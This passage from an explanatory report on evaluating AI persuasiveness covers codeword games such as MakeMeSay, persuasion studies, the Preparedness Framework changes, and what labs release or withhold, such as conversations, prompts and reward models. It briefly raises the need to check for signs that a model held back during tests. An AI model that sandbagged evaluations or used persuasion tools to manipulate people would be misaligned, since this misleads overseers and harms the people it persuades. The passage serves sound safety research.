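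That conclusion doesn't follow, because steering a conversation towards a codeword is a different skill from changing someone's mind about housing policy. Grok 4.20 was also one of six models in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. xAI tested only the single-agent version, although customers can use a version in which several agents work together.

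OpenAI created MakeMeSay and used it in its 2024 system card for the model o1. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would handle the problem through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These steps can reduce harm, but they don't measure how persuasive the models are. Akbulut and colleagues also list Anthropic and Meta among the developers whose public documents refer to manipulation or related risks. Such references show that a company has considered the subject, but a reader would need the conditions in the worked report to compare its models with another company's.

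### What to release and what to withhold

Publishing data lets others find mistakes that peer review can miss. The widely cited study of GPT-4 debates by Salvi and colleagues passed peer review with a miscalculated p-value, which was later corrected. But some of the data and models in this field could also help persuaders. A trained persuasion model or reward model is ready to use, and conversations labelled with opinion changes can be used to build one.

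The two teams with the largest experiments released different materials. King announced that Google DeepMind was publishing everything needed to repeat its studies with human participants, and hoped this would help protect people. For the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues released aggregated data and analysis code but withheld the raw conversations for privacy reasons. Their list of available materials doesn't include the trained models.

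For the 2026 experiments, the researchers published the exact instructions they gave the models, the data needed to reproduce the results, and 24 example conversations. AISI policy prevents them from sharing the other conversations with third parties. They say this is because the conversations often contain personal data and could be used, together with the opinion changes, to train persuasion models.

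These decisions conflict less than they seem to. Questionnaires and analysis code help people measure persuasion but give a campaign little it couldn't easily write itself. The same is true of a short prompt telling a model to supply facts, especially now that the finding is public. A prompt that testers found through a long and expensive search would be more sensitive, because publishing it would spare others the search.

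The case for withholding is strongest for reward models. Using one to select messages helped open models much more than commercial ones in 2025, so releasing it would most help groups that run open models on their own machines, where no company can stop them. These groups could collect their own data, but the cost would deter a small group much more than a government.

Withholding conversations also prevents outsiders from recounting the claims under different rules, checking how often a model followed its instructions, or looking for signs that it held back. The 2026 team reduced this problem by releasing measures calculated from the conversations. They could go further by running other researchers' code on the transcripts and returning only the totals.

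Companies could tell the public much more about their test results without adding any danger. Google DeepMind's framework says the company aims to tell governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that the company hasn't reduced, and that it may consider telling other organisations. Companies could also publish the size of effect that would trigger an alert and the share of people who changed their minds without AI. These figures would help readers judge a result without helping anyone make a system more persuasive.
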